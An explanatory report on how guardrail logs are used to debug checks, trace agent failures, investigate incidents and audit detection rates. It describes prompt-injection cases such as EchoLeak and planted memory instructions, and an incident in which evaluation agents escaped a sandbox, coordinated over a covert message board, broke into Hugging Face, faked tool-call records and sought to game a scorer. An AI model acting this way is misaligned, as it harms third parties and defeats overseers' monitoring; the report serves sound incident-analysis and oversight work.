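A missing entry usually points to a configuration problem. Redpanda's checklist for a guardrail that doesn't fire begins with whether someone has disabled the guardrail or one of its policies. The engineer then confirms that the model provider's settings refer to this guardrail, that the policy applies in the right direction (input or output), and that the request went through the gateway. An entry can also be missing because the check was never turned on. Microsoft's *Content filters* lists the check for indirect prompt injection as off by default, and the check also requires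 the developer to format embedded documents in a particular way. If a developer wrongly assumes that it is on, hidden instructions could reach the model with no record of any check.

Sometimes the configuration looks correct and the check still doesn't fire. In *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, Klymok (2025) attached a content filter to a GPT-4.1 deployment, used the deployment in an agent, and tried to trigger every category. The agent answered normally each time. A Microsoft moderator replied that the filter worked on the "Try it out" test page but not when an agent called the same model, and suggested that the fault was in the platform. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete, because Klymok had reported failures in both the test environment (the "Playground") and the API and never mentioned a successful test. The moderator also recommended calling the same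 deployment directly, which is a useful test. If the filter fires on a direct call but not through the agent, the engineer knows the problem is in the agent's route.

A regression test for a miss should follow the same route as the user's request. In this case, if the moderator was right, a test that used only the test page would have passed even though the agent had no working filter.

If the check did run, the engineer looks at its threshold and category. In *Content filter severity downgrade*, a support case on Microsoft's forum, a customer suspected that sensitive prompts were passing a filter with a high threshold. Support staff found filter settings that blocked the prompts and tested the customer's type of application code with the filter on. The customer confirmed that this resolved the case. If the category is wrong, the engineer needs a different fix. For example, a violence filter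 might correctly find no violence in a message that encourages self-harm, and making it stricter would mostly add false positives.

Before adopting a stricter setting, the engineer runs it on harmless cases from the regression test, because the fix for the leaked account number might also redact order numbers of the same length. But a regression test contains only cases someone thought to include, so many teams also try the new setting on live traffic.

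### Trying a rule in detect-only mode

Detect-only mode lets engineers test a new rule on real requests without changing what users receive. Redpanda recommends the mode for staging a change, and Amazon added the option to Bedrock in April 2025.

たかくに (2025), an engineer at the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, tried Detect mode that month in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails の検出アクションで Detect モードが利用可能になりました*, a post announcing the feature. He sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet a four-character message, which he masked in the post, and an instruction to answer only with a list of songs. The trace recorded an insult with high confidence and the action "NONE", and the model replied with a list of songs.

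The trace also showed that the guardrail had inspected only 4 of the 37 characters in the input. The other 33 were the instruction, which the code had not marked for inspection. An insult there would have gone unrecorded, and an engineer who looked only at the verdict might have concluded that the rule had missed it.

Another problem with his code is that the part he kept from a published sample prints the guardrail's trace only if the guardrail has intervened. In detect-only mode the guardrail never intervenes, so that part printed nothing, and he saw the verdict only because he had added a line to print the entire response. A team that reused the sample unchanged could run a new rule for a month and collect no verdicts.

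To compare two rules, engineers keep enforcing the old rule and run the new one beside it in detect-only mode, so each request gets two verdicts. Suppose the bank does this for 10,000 requests. The old rule flags 120, the new rule flags 95, and both flag the same 80. Only the old rule flags the other 40, and only the new rule flags the other 15, so reviewers can learn how the rules differ by reading those 55 requests.

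If 34 of the 40 turn out to be harmless, switching rules would stop 34 false positives but let through 6 real violations. If 11 of the other 15 are real violations, the new rule would catch those and add 4 false positives. The bank would then catch 5 more violations and wrongly flag 30 fewer requests. It might still keep the old rule if the 6 violations the new rule would miss were serious, such as leaked account numbers. These figures are invented, but they show why the total number of flags is a poor basis for the decision, because the total could also fall from 120 to 95 under a rule that missed more violations.

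Violations that both rules miss don't appear in the comparison, so people have to review a sample of unflagged traffic to find them. The comparison can also be incomplete where the old rule blocks a request before the model runs, because there is no output for a new output rule to check. It also doesn't show how people or agents would react to the new rule's blocks, for example by rephrasing a request or retrying a tool call.

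An A/B test can measure those reactions by enforcing each rule on a different share of the traffic. Azure has supported this since February 2025 by letting developers choose a filter configuration for each request. But each request gets only one verdict, so engineers can't compare the rules on the same request, and an untested rule can block real customers.

### Finding the step where a long run went wrong

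An engineer can read every message in a short chat, but an agent may take dozens of steps, and a guardrail can fire, or a user can notice harm, long after the original mistake. Researchers call finding that mistake "failure attribution". They mostly study wrong answers rather than guardrail violations, but the problem is similar to tracing a leaked number or a forbidden email back to its source.

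The best-known benchmark is Who&When, from 2025. *FALAT* (2026) describes it as containing 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, some generated automatically and others designed by hand. For each run, human annotators identified the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a method finds that exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that agent accuracy is a coarser measure, because an agent may act many times in a run, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found markedly lower step accuracy than agent accuracy for every method it tested.

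Shah and Kathrotia report that the best of the benchmark's three initial methods found the right step in 14.2% of cases. Newer models alone have done only slightly better. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (*DeFA*, October 2026) gave three recent models the whole trace at once and asked them to find the error, and step accuracy was between 14.7% and 17.9%.

Their own method, DeFA, does much better. It first uses a model to map which steps used information from earlier ones. It then looks for suspicious steps, follows their effects through the map, and tries to determine which correction would have turned failure into success. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared two rankings but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was in the table. The error became visible only at step 19, when the system gave a wrong count, but DeFA correctly traced it to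 step 16.

The following results are for one of the three models, GLM-5.2, on Who&When.

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole trace at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Check the steps one by one | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Repeatedly choose which half contains the error | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

DeFA's advantage almost disappears if an answer within three steps of the correct one is good enough. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading the whole trace at once was slightly better on that measure, at 72.8% against 69.0% for DeFA. An engineer who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway could therefore start with a simple prompt. Software that repairs the identified step automatically would need the exact step, and even DeFA gets that wrong in nearly half of these runs.

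These scores measure agreement with the human annotators. They don't measure how often an engineer working alone would find the right step, or how much faster an engineer would be with such a tool.

Results are higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators made 12,326 failed runs by inserting a single error into successful ones and keeping only those where the error changed the outcome. The answer key is more certain because the creators know where they put each error. On 300 of the text runs, DeFA found the exact step 80.3% of the time with GLM-5.2. But the same model reached 69.7% by just reading the whole trace, compared with 17.9% on the original benchmark. This difference suggests that inserted errors are easier to find than natural ones, so the 80.3% probably overstates how well DeFA would do on a real failure. DeFA also named the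 right type of error in only 41.0% of the runs, and an engineer often needs the type to choose a fix.

A method may also receive clues an engineer wouldn't have, so *BLADE* (2026) withheld the correct answers to the tasks and removed data that revealed where the benchmark's creators had inserted the errors.

Accuracy also depends heavily on what the trace records. Shah and Kathrotia inserted faults into 120 agent runs, including hidden instructions in retrieved content and user constraints that disappeared when the system summarised a long conversation. They tried to trace each fault to its source using three kinds of record. They found the right step in 10.8% of the runs with spans in the style of OpenTelemetry's conventions, 16.7% with a log of tool calls alone, and 98.3% with detailed records of everything that moved between the agent's prompt, memory, files and other agents.

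The 98.3% is likely to be a best case, because the authors designed those records to capture the kinds of faults they inserted. The more useful result is that accuracy fell to 48.3% when they removed the fields that show which earlier text each new piece of text came from. For the bank, such a field would link the leaked account number in the assistant's answer to the document it came from. Without it, the engineer would have to search every document the assistant had read and guess which copy of the number the model had used.

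## How are the records used to investigate an incident?

An incident investigator has to explain what went wrong, often to people outside the team, while an engineer debugging a guardrail can stop once the check works. If a bank's AI assistant has shown a customer someone else's account number, the bank needs to know how many other customers were shown such numbers, whether any check detected it, and whether an employee received a warning and didn't act on it.

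The investigation usually involves six steps, although new evidence often sends investigators back to an earlier one.

1. Copy the logs, settings and affected text before routine deletion, a repair or an attacker removes them.
2. Put the events in order, using trace identifiers and correcting for clocks that disagree.
3. Find out which versions of the model and guardrails were live, and with which thresholds, modes and permissions.
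4. List the checks that should have run, and look for a pass, a violation, an error or no entry for each.
5. Follow every alert to the person who received it, and establish what they concluded and did.
6. Compare the result with evidence from elsewhere, such as complaints or another company's logs.

Guardrail software can supply much of the evidence for the first four steps, but the fifth depends on pager messages, support tickets and people's memories. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) argues that monitoring has to preserve this organisational context along with the technical data. The context includes changes to safeguards, oversight arrangements and escalation paths, which are the rules for who must hear about a problem and who may stop a system. The paper also cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated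 monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, so an investigation may start without any violation record.

### The evidence to keep

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the possible causes of an incident and considers what evidence would reveal each one. It divides the causes into three groups. System factors are fixed features of the agent, such as its training, its system prompt and the software around the model. Contextual factors are specific to one run, such as an ambiguous task, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking or misunderstanding an input. The paper uses this term only to classify behaviour and doesn't assume that agents think like people.

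To tell these causes apart, they want developers and deployers to keep three kinds of information. The first is a log of the inputs and outputs of every component, including "classifiers and other guardrails". A violation record is therefore a small part of the evidence. The log should also contain the prompts, the content the agent fetched, its written reasoning and its actions, along with timestamps and identifiers for the session and component.

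The second is information about the system. An incident report should give the exact version of the model and the settings that affect randomness, so that someone can try to reproduce the event. Developers should also keep change logs for the model and its surrounding software. In severe cases, investigators may need access to the same version of the model.

The third concerns tools. Developers should record what the agent tried to do with each tool, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use. The tool's state is easy to forget, but it can help explain an incident. If a shopping agent buys two kettles, the log of its actions may show it adding only one, because the other was already in the basket.

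Ezell and colleagues give a table that matches evidence to causes. It lists logs from the surrounding software, including guardrail outputs, as useful only for finding system factors. This seems too narrow, because a record of a guardrail flagging hidden instructions in a supplier's contract is direct evidence of a contextual factor.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates how missing evidence can limit an investigation. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public information shows that the software around the model stopped neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, but not whether the model mistook the instructions for a genuine request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To investigate this, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate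 prompts and the model's reasoning. They would also need the change logs to judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) extends the list for cases in which an attacker has compromised an agent. It adds everything an agent reads from and writes to its memory, the chain of people and agents that delegated a task, the boundaries between trusted and untrusted components, and all messages between agents. These additions are useful, though the paper's description of the earlier framework as covering non-security incidents is a little unfair, since EchoLeak is a security flaw.

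An attacker could plant an instruction in an agent's memory in March that leads to a fraudulent payment in May. The log of the May run would show the agent reading its own notes, which looks harmless. Investigators would need a record of the March write to trace the payment back to the attacker.

Pustozerova and colleagues also separate what an agent could do from what it did. An agent may have had permission to use twenty tools and used three, or a design may have required human approval that nobody gave in practice. They warn that detailed logs can still be hard to interpret, because an entry like "clicked on this region of the page" is much less useful than "clicked the approve button". Their list draws on input from 23 experts, and they haven't tested it on a real investigation.

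### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

A large incident in July 2026 shows how these records are used. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Some got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but they had turned an internal server for software packages into a message board.

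There are two detailed accounts of the incident. One is a technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026. The other is an outside investigation of the agents' conduct, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. An internal research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model, for the rest.

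The table follows OpenAI's account of the warnings and the responses.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | No response reported |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about network scanning | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
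| 4–6 July | The package server failed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | | Staff resumed the cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a security incident | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer |
| 19 July | The security tool raised an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Responders began stopping the runs |
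| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI informed Hugging Face |

### Warnings that did not stop the evaluation

OpenAI doesn't identify the team that noticed the message board in late May or say whom it told. Unless someone wrote down the observation at the time, it is hard for an investigator to establish whether the team misjudged what it saw or reported it to someone who took no action. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

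The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face, and within about a day of the agents gaining administrator rights on the package server. According to OpenAI, the responders correctly linked the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route through the network. The tool had therefore detected a real problem, and the responders had understood much of it. A more sensitive detector would have made no difference, because the run continued after a decision by on-call staff.

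An investigator would want to know what those staff could see, what rules they were following and whether they had the authority to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons, but it reports that during the repairs of 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or how much the communication mattered. The responders had found the board more than a week earlier, so the information must have stopped somewhere between them and the leaders, and only the escalation records could show where.

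Records of successful blocks can also make a system look safer than it is. In OpenAI's timeline, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. Anyone who looked at those entries that day had reason to think the repair had worked. By 8 July the agents had reached the internet again through a weakness that nobody knew about, so no rule existed to block them.

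The tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders acting on it began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and created a new administrator account. A timeline that contained only "alert received, runs stopped" would hide the delay and what happened during it. Investigators need to know when the tool raised the alert, when a person first read it, when staff decided what to do and when that decision took effect.

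OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity when its monitors page them about severe behaviour, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the responders to the June alert would probably have stopped the evaluation, because they had confirmed that the activity was real.

### Safeguards that were not running

In OpenAI's products, classifiers check requests for signs of dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI turned them off for ExploitGym to measure what the models could do without them. The agents also ran without the production system prompts and without auto-review, in which a second model checks tool calls that need special permissions before they run. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of some internal agents, but mainly those used for coding, not those in research evaluations.

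These guardrails therefore produced no violation records during the attack, which someone reading the logs could mistake for a failure to detect it. To rule that out, the investigator has to check the run's configuration, then find out who approved it and what they expected to replace the classifiers. In this case, they were relying on sandbox isolation, network controls and security monitoring.

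OpenAI says its production classifiers would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym outputs as unsafe. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the flags would have helped staff detect the incident. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a classifier for dangerous cyber activity should flag an agent that is doing the task as intended. If the classifier had also flagged the attack on Hugging Face, staff would have had to find that alert among all the others. The classifiers might still have prevented the attack by blocking both kinds of activity. Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although they didn't investigate the question.

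### Running monitors on stored transcripts

A transcript is the stored record of one agent's run, including its reasoning, its tool calls and their results. OpenAI kept transcripts of the evaluations, so it could run monitors on them afterwards. It reports that, in preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested.

It also reviewed the reasoning and actions in millions of earlier training and evaluation runs, and found trends that no single alert could have shown. In one training run that contributed to the research model, unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant overall, but more serious forms, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had also become more common.

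Combining records also revealed a likely cause. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the unsolved tasks were a contextual factor, and training that rewarded persistence and collaboration was a system factor.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions after the incident. Its strongest claim is that the current system, if it had been running in July, would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't describe the test behind this claim, the time of the first alert or the number of false alarms.

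This deserves less weight than a real alert. The people who improved the monitor already knew what had happened, and OpenAI says that hindsight helped it find more of this type of behaviour in its reviews. A monitor will usually do well on the incident that shaped it but could do much worse on a different kind of attack. OpenAI doesn't say whether it tested the monitor on incidents its designers hadn't studied.

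The missing false-alarm rate matters because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, according to Wijk and colleagues. If there were 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them (a made-up rate), staff would have received 200 false alarms along with the real ones. Even a fairly accurate monitor could have produced more alerts than an on-call team could examine in a day.

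Like detect-only mode, a test on stored transcripts can't show how agents would have reacted to a block. If auto-review had stopped an agent's first dangerous action, the rest of the transcript would have been different, so the number of later actions the monitor would have flagged is weak evidence of how many it would have prevented.

Someone would also have had to act on the page. The June alert gave OpenAI two weeks' warning, and the evaluation still went ahead. A little over a day's warning would have been enough only if the new procedure had also been in force and staff had followed it.

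A better retrospective test would mix transcripts from the incident with a large number from ordinary runs, give them to a monitor designed without knowledge of the incident, and have people review the alerts without knowing which transcripts came from the incident. This would measure false alarms and reduce the effect of hindsight. It still wouldn't show how agents or staff would have responded, so OpenAI would also need to stage violations in a live system.

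An investigator has to keep these later results separate from what happened at the time. Suppose a timeline contains the entry "9 July: reasoning monitor flags agent", but the monitor read the transcript in August. A reader would wrongly assume that someone received a warning in July and let the run continue, as happened in June. The entry should give the monitor's version and the date it ran. If no check ran in July, the investigator should ask managers why they left it off. The investigator should also ask why the June alert, which flagged a confirmed problem, didn't stop the run. The August result is mainly a reason to test the monitor in live use.

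### Matching OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, which Wijk and colleagues cite, the company cut off the intruders' access on 13 July. The agents' transcripts support that date, since they also show the agents losing access then.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected its data. On 20 July, details that appeared in both companies' records made the connection clear. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its response. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account during its investigation.

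No trace identifier linked OpenAI's logs to Hugging Face's, as one would within a single company, so people had to match them by hand using the credentials, server names and accounts that appeared in both. Hugging Face could examine what had happened on its own machines, while OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' reasoning and the commands they sent. If OpenAI had deleted the transcripts after the evaluation, Hugging Face could still have investigated the break-in, but it would have had little evidence of why the agents had chosen it as a target.

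### An outside investigation with the company's records

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had no direct access to the infrastructure, so they requested data and OpenAI supplied it. They couldn't question the main research model either, because OpenAI had deactivated it. This ruled out the kind of reconstruction that Ezell and colleagues recommend for severe incidents.

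OpenAI also limited what the investigators could cover and publish. It restricted the period in scope to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the signs in May and the activity of 19 July. The effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation were also out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a high-level description of its scope and terms. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

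They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or try to confirm it, so their work doesn't support the claim that monitoring would have caught the attack a day early. OpenAI did hire the security company CrowdStrike to help validate "key findings", but doesn't say whether this claim was one of them.

On the first two visits, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. These transcripts were useful for reconstructing the attack, but they couldn't show how many agents had used the message board without joining the attack. After the investigators raised concerns about completeness, OpenAI ran a broader search for agents that had interacted with the main board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the first set.

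The investigators say the additional data substantially deepened their understanding and led them to expand and revise the report. For example, they had mistaken "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. It was actually the name of an agent, usually one that had coordinated much of the work. With the larger dataset, they could also compare agents that joined the attack with those that didn't. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon took part.

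Even this set had gaps. To estimate their size, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the action that posted it. They concluded that agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. But most transcripts were missing some of the agent's actions, often because its environment had reset, so the transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of the activity. Some agents had also communicated elsewhere. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

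Some entries were also false. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had altered what a tool call appeared to have done. The cases investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' findings unless those logs are different from the transcripts OpenAI supplied.

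Another weakness was that Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The agents produced more than a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another reported differences between datasets that didn't exist. A third described an agent's attempt to insert a malicious change into Hugging Face's code but didn't make clear that the attempt was deceptive. The investigators corrected the errors they noticed and expect others remain.

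The two reports also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into marking impossible tasks as passed. Their explanation fits the messages they quote, and many agents already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution. But it rests partly on summaries by the unreliable analysis agents, so it is uncertain how much each motive mattered.

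### Writing the incident report

An incident report can't include everything the investigators collected. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company should preserve from what it should disclose, since full logs can contain personal data and trade secrets. How much to disclose depends on the report's purpose, and Sidhu and colleagues find no agreement on what that purpose is. A report meant to establish the cause needs detailed technical evidence, but one that only alerts a regulator to a possible problem can be much shorter, provided the company keeps the rest of the evidence.

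They recommend reporting in stages, with an initial report followed by updates under the same identifier, and marking each answer as known, estimated or unknown. In the Hugging Face case, the time of the alert on 19 July would be marked as known, and the times that Wijk and colleagues reconstructed for the agents' actions would be marked as estimated.

Investigators can reasonably date the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's reporting template asks for the dates on which an incident started, ended and was detected, but doesn't formally define them. OpenAI's incident could have started on 20 April, when an agent first wrote an unauthorised file to the package server, or on 11 July, when agents first obtained data from inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could be said to have detected the problem on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in,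 or on 20 July, when it linked its agents to the break-in, a week after the break-in had ended.

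## Can an auditor tell from the records whether a guardrail works?

Violation records let an auditor measure how many of a guardrail's flags were mistaken, but not how many violations it missed. To find missed violations, the auditor has to examine traffic that the guardrail let through, and when violations are rare, this takes more reading than most auditors have time for.

An auditor has to determine separately whether the guardrail was suitably designed, whether it ran on all the traffic it should have, and whether its verdicts were right.

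### Design and coverage

A guardrail can work as intended and still not cover the main risk. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's guardrails block only clearly inappropriate content, which doesn't include bad mortgage advice, so there would probably be no violation record. The researchers propose that organisations keep a dated trail of approvals, test results, version changes and waivers, which are permissions to skip a requirement. An auditor could use this trail to find out whether anyone at the bank had considered unsuitable advice as a risk and tested for it before release.

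A design fault can also stop a check from ever firing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders and the automated gate meant to catch its failures. In 100 test conversations, the gate flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. A language model also scored each conversation, and in a set of 220 it noted a suspected bug in 125. But the gate didn't use the scores or notes, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule. An auditor reading the gate's log would have seen a check that ran every time and passed every conversation. The researchers work for the agent's maker, and a program generated the conversations with an emphasis on difficult cases, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere.

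To test coverage, the auditor compares the guardrail's log with an independent count of the traffic. If a gateway handled 1,000,000 requests and the guardrail logged 994,000 completed checks, someone has to account for the other 6,000. The comparison requires a log that includes passes, and the log is good evidence only if the auditor can establish that it is complete.

### How an auditor tests the verdicts

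The auditor first defines the population as every interaction the guardrail should have checked in a given period, including any whose check failed, and chooses a unit to count, such as a conversation or a message. A twenty-message conversation counts once if the unit is a conversation and twenty times if it is a message, so the same guardrail will usually have a higher flag rate per conversation than per message.

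User reports are a poor guide to how often people see content that breaks a platform's rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, estimates the share of views that go to such content. Across different rules, that share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

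Next, the auditor draws a sample. The AUASB, which sets auditing standards in Australia, requires a method that gives every item in the population a chance of selection. Older guidance from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, recommends a method that can select items from the entire period under audit. If a company loosened its guardrail in November, a sample drawn only from October wouldn't show the change.

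People then label each sampled interaction as a violation or harmless, using the policy in force at the time. They should not see the guardrail's verdict before they label. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study that used a language model as a judge, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which biases the human label towards that verdict.

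Labellers also miss defects. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently check 80 conversations for defects. The two labellers agreed on 72 (90%), but chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement because most of the conversations had no defect. One person found 15 defects and the other found 9. In seven of the eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect. An audit of rare violations therefore needs at least two labellers per interaction and a way to settle disagreements. Pinterest validates its AI labeller against the majority vote of three people. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a reference set, labelled by subject experts, that the company uses as its ground truth.

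Finally, the auditor compares the labels with the guardrail's verdicts and reports the result with a margin of error, often a 95% confidence interval. This is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. It accounts only for chance differences between samples, not for labellers' mistakes or a sample from the wrong population.

### Precision, recall and the false-positive rate

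Three measures describe how good the verdicts are.

- Precision is the share of flagged interactions that are real violations.
- Recall is the share of real violations that the guardrail flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless interactions that the guardrail flags. Statisticians often use its complement, specificity, which is the share of harmless interactions that pass.

Suppose a guardrail checks 1,000,000 interactions, of which 1,000 are violations. Its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 0.5%. These invented figures give the following results.

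| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,895 | 994,105 | 1,000,000 |

The log contains 5,895 flags, but only 900 mark actual violations, so precision is about 15%. Harmless interactions outnumber violations 999 to 1, so even a false-positive rate of 0.5% produces more than five false flags for every correct one.

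Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading here. This guardrail's accuracy is 99.5%, but a guardrail that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) found the same problem with a simple keyword filter, which was nearly 95% accurate on 1.7 million comments from news sites but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. They argue that platforms required to report the "accuracy" of their moderation should report precision and recall.

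An auditor can estimate precision with fairly little labeling. If the auditor labels 400 randomly chosen flags from the example, about 61 should be real violations, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 19%.

### Why reviewing flags cannot reveal recall

A second guardrail could raise the same 5,895 flags, 900 of them for real violations, but miss 8,100 violations instead of 100, for a recall of 10%. An auditor could read every flag from both guardrails and find no difference.

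Financial auditors have a similar problem. The PCAOB gives the example of receivables, the money that customers owe a company. An auditor can confirm every debt in the company's books with the customer who owes it, but this may not reveal debts the company never recorded.

The auditor therefore has to sample unflagged interactions. Even if a random sample of 2,000 contains no violations, recall could be far below 100%. If a fraction p of unflagged interactions are violations, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. With a sample of 2,000, the auditor can be 95% confident only that p is below about 0.15%. That allows up to about 1,490 missed violations among all 994,105 unflagged interactions, so recall could be as low as 900 / (900 + 1,490), or about 38%.

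The sample was also likely to be clean. With 100 misses among nearly a million unflagged interactions, a sample of 2,000 contains 0.2 misses on average and has an 82% chance of containing none.

Increasing the sample size improves the estimate slowly. Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 20% takes about 96,000 labels, or 1,600 hours of reading at one minute per label. The miss rate in the example is about 1 in 10,000, for which the same formula gives roughly 950,000 labels. Correcting for sampling such a large share of the traffic would roughly halve that number, but half a million conversations are still too many for an auditor to read.

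### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Misses are often more common among interactions that scored just below the guardrail's threshold. An auditor can sample these more heavily, then weight the results so each group counts in proportion to its size.

Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged interactions scored just below the threshold and contain 80 of the 100 misses. The auditor labels a random 1,000 of them and finds four violations. Each labeled interaction represents 20 in the group, so the auditor estimates 80 misses there. A random sample of 1,000 from all the unflagged traffic would probably have found none.

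If the auditor also labels 1,000 of the other 974,105 interactions, each label represents about 974 of them. The sample will almost certainly contain no violations, but the upper limit for this group would still be around 2,900 misses. A single violation in the sample would add about 974 misses to the estimate. Sampling near the threshold therefore works well for finding borderline misses and showing that recall is below 100%. It is much weaker at ruling out violations that the guardrail confidently scored as safe, such as those in a language it handles badly.

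Wei and colleagues tested a version of this method on six Reddit forums. They trained a classifier to score comments for personal attacks, sorted the comments still visible into eight equal groups by score, and labelled 50 from each group. They estimated that this needs 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. In r/politics, about 7% of visible comments were personal attacks, and moderators had removed at most about 10% of all attacks. In r/legaladvice the upper limit was 84%, but the true share could be far lower, because the calculation counted every removed comment as an attack and moderators there also remove many comments for being off topic.

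The gain depends on how well the scores predict violations. At Pinterest, the chance of selecting an item depends on its views multiplied by a risk score, with a small minimum so that nothing is excluded. Dobi and colleagues report that samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. In a simulation, using the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample much more on risky items, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few violations with low scores then had very large weights. When the researchers made the risk score less reliable, the estimates stayed correct on average but became less precise.

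The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) describes a related method for YouTube, where uniform samples usually contained too few violations for an accurate estimate.

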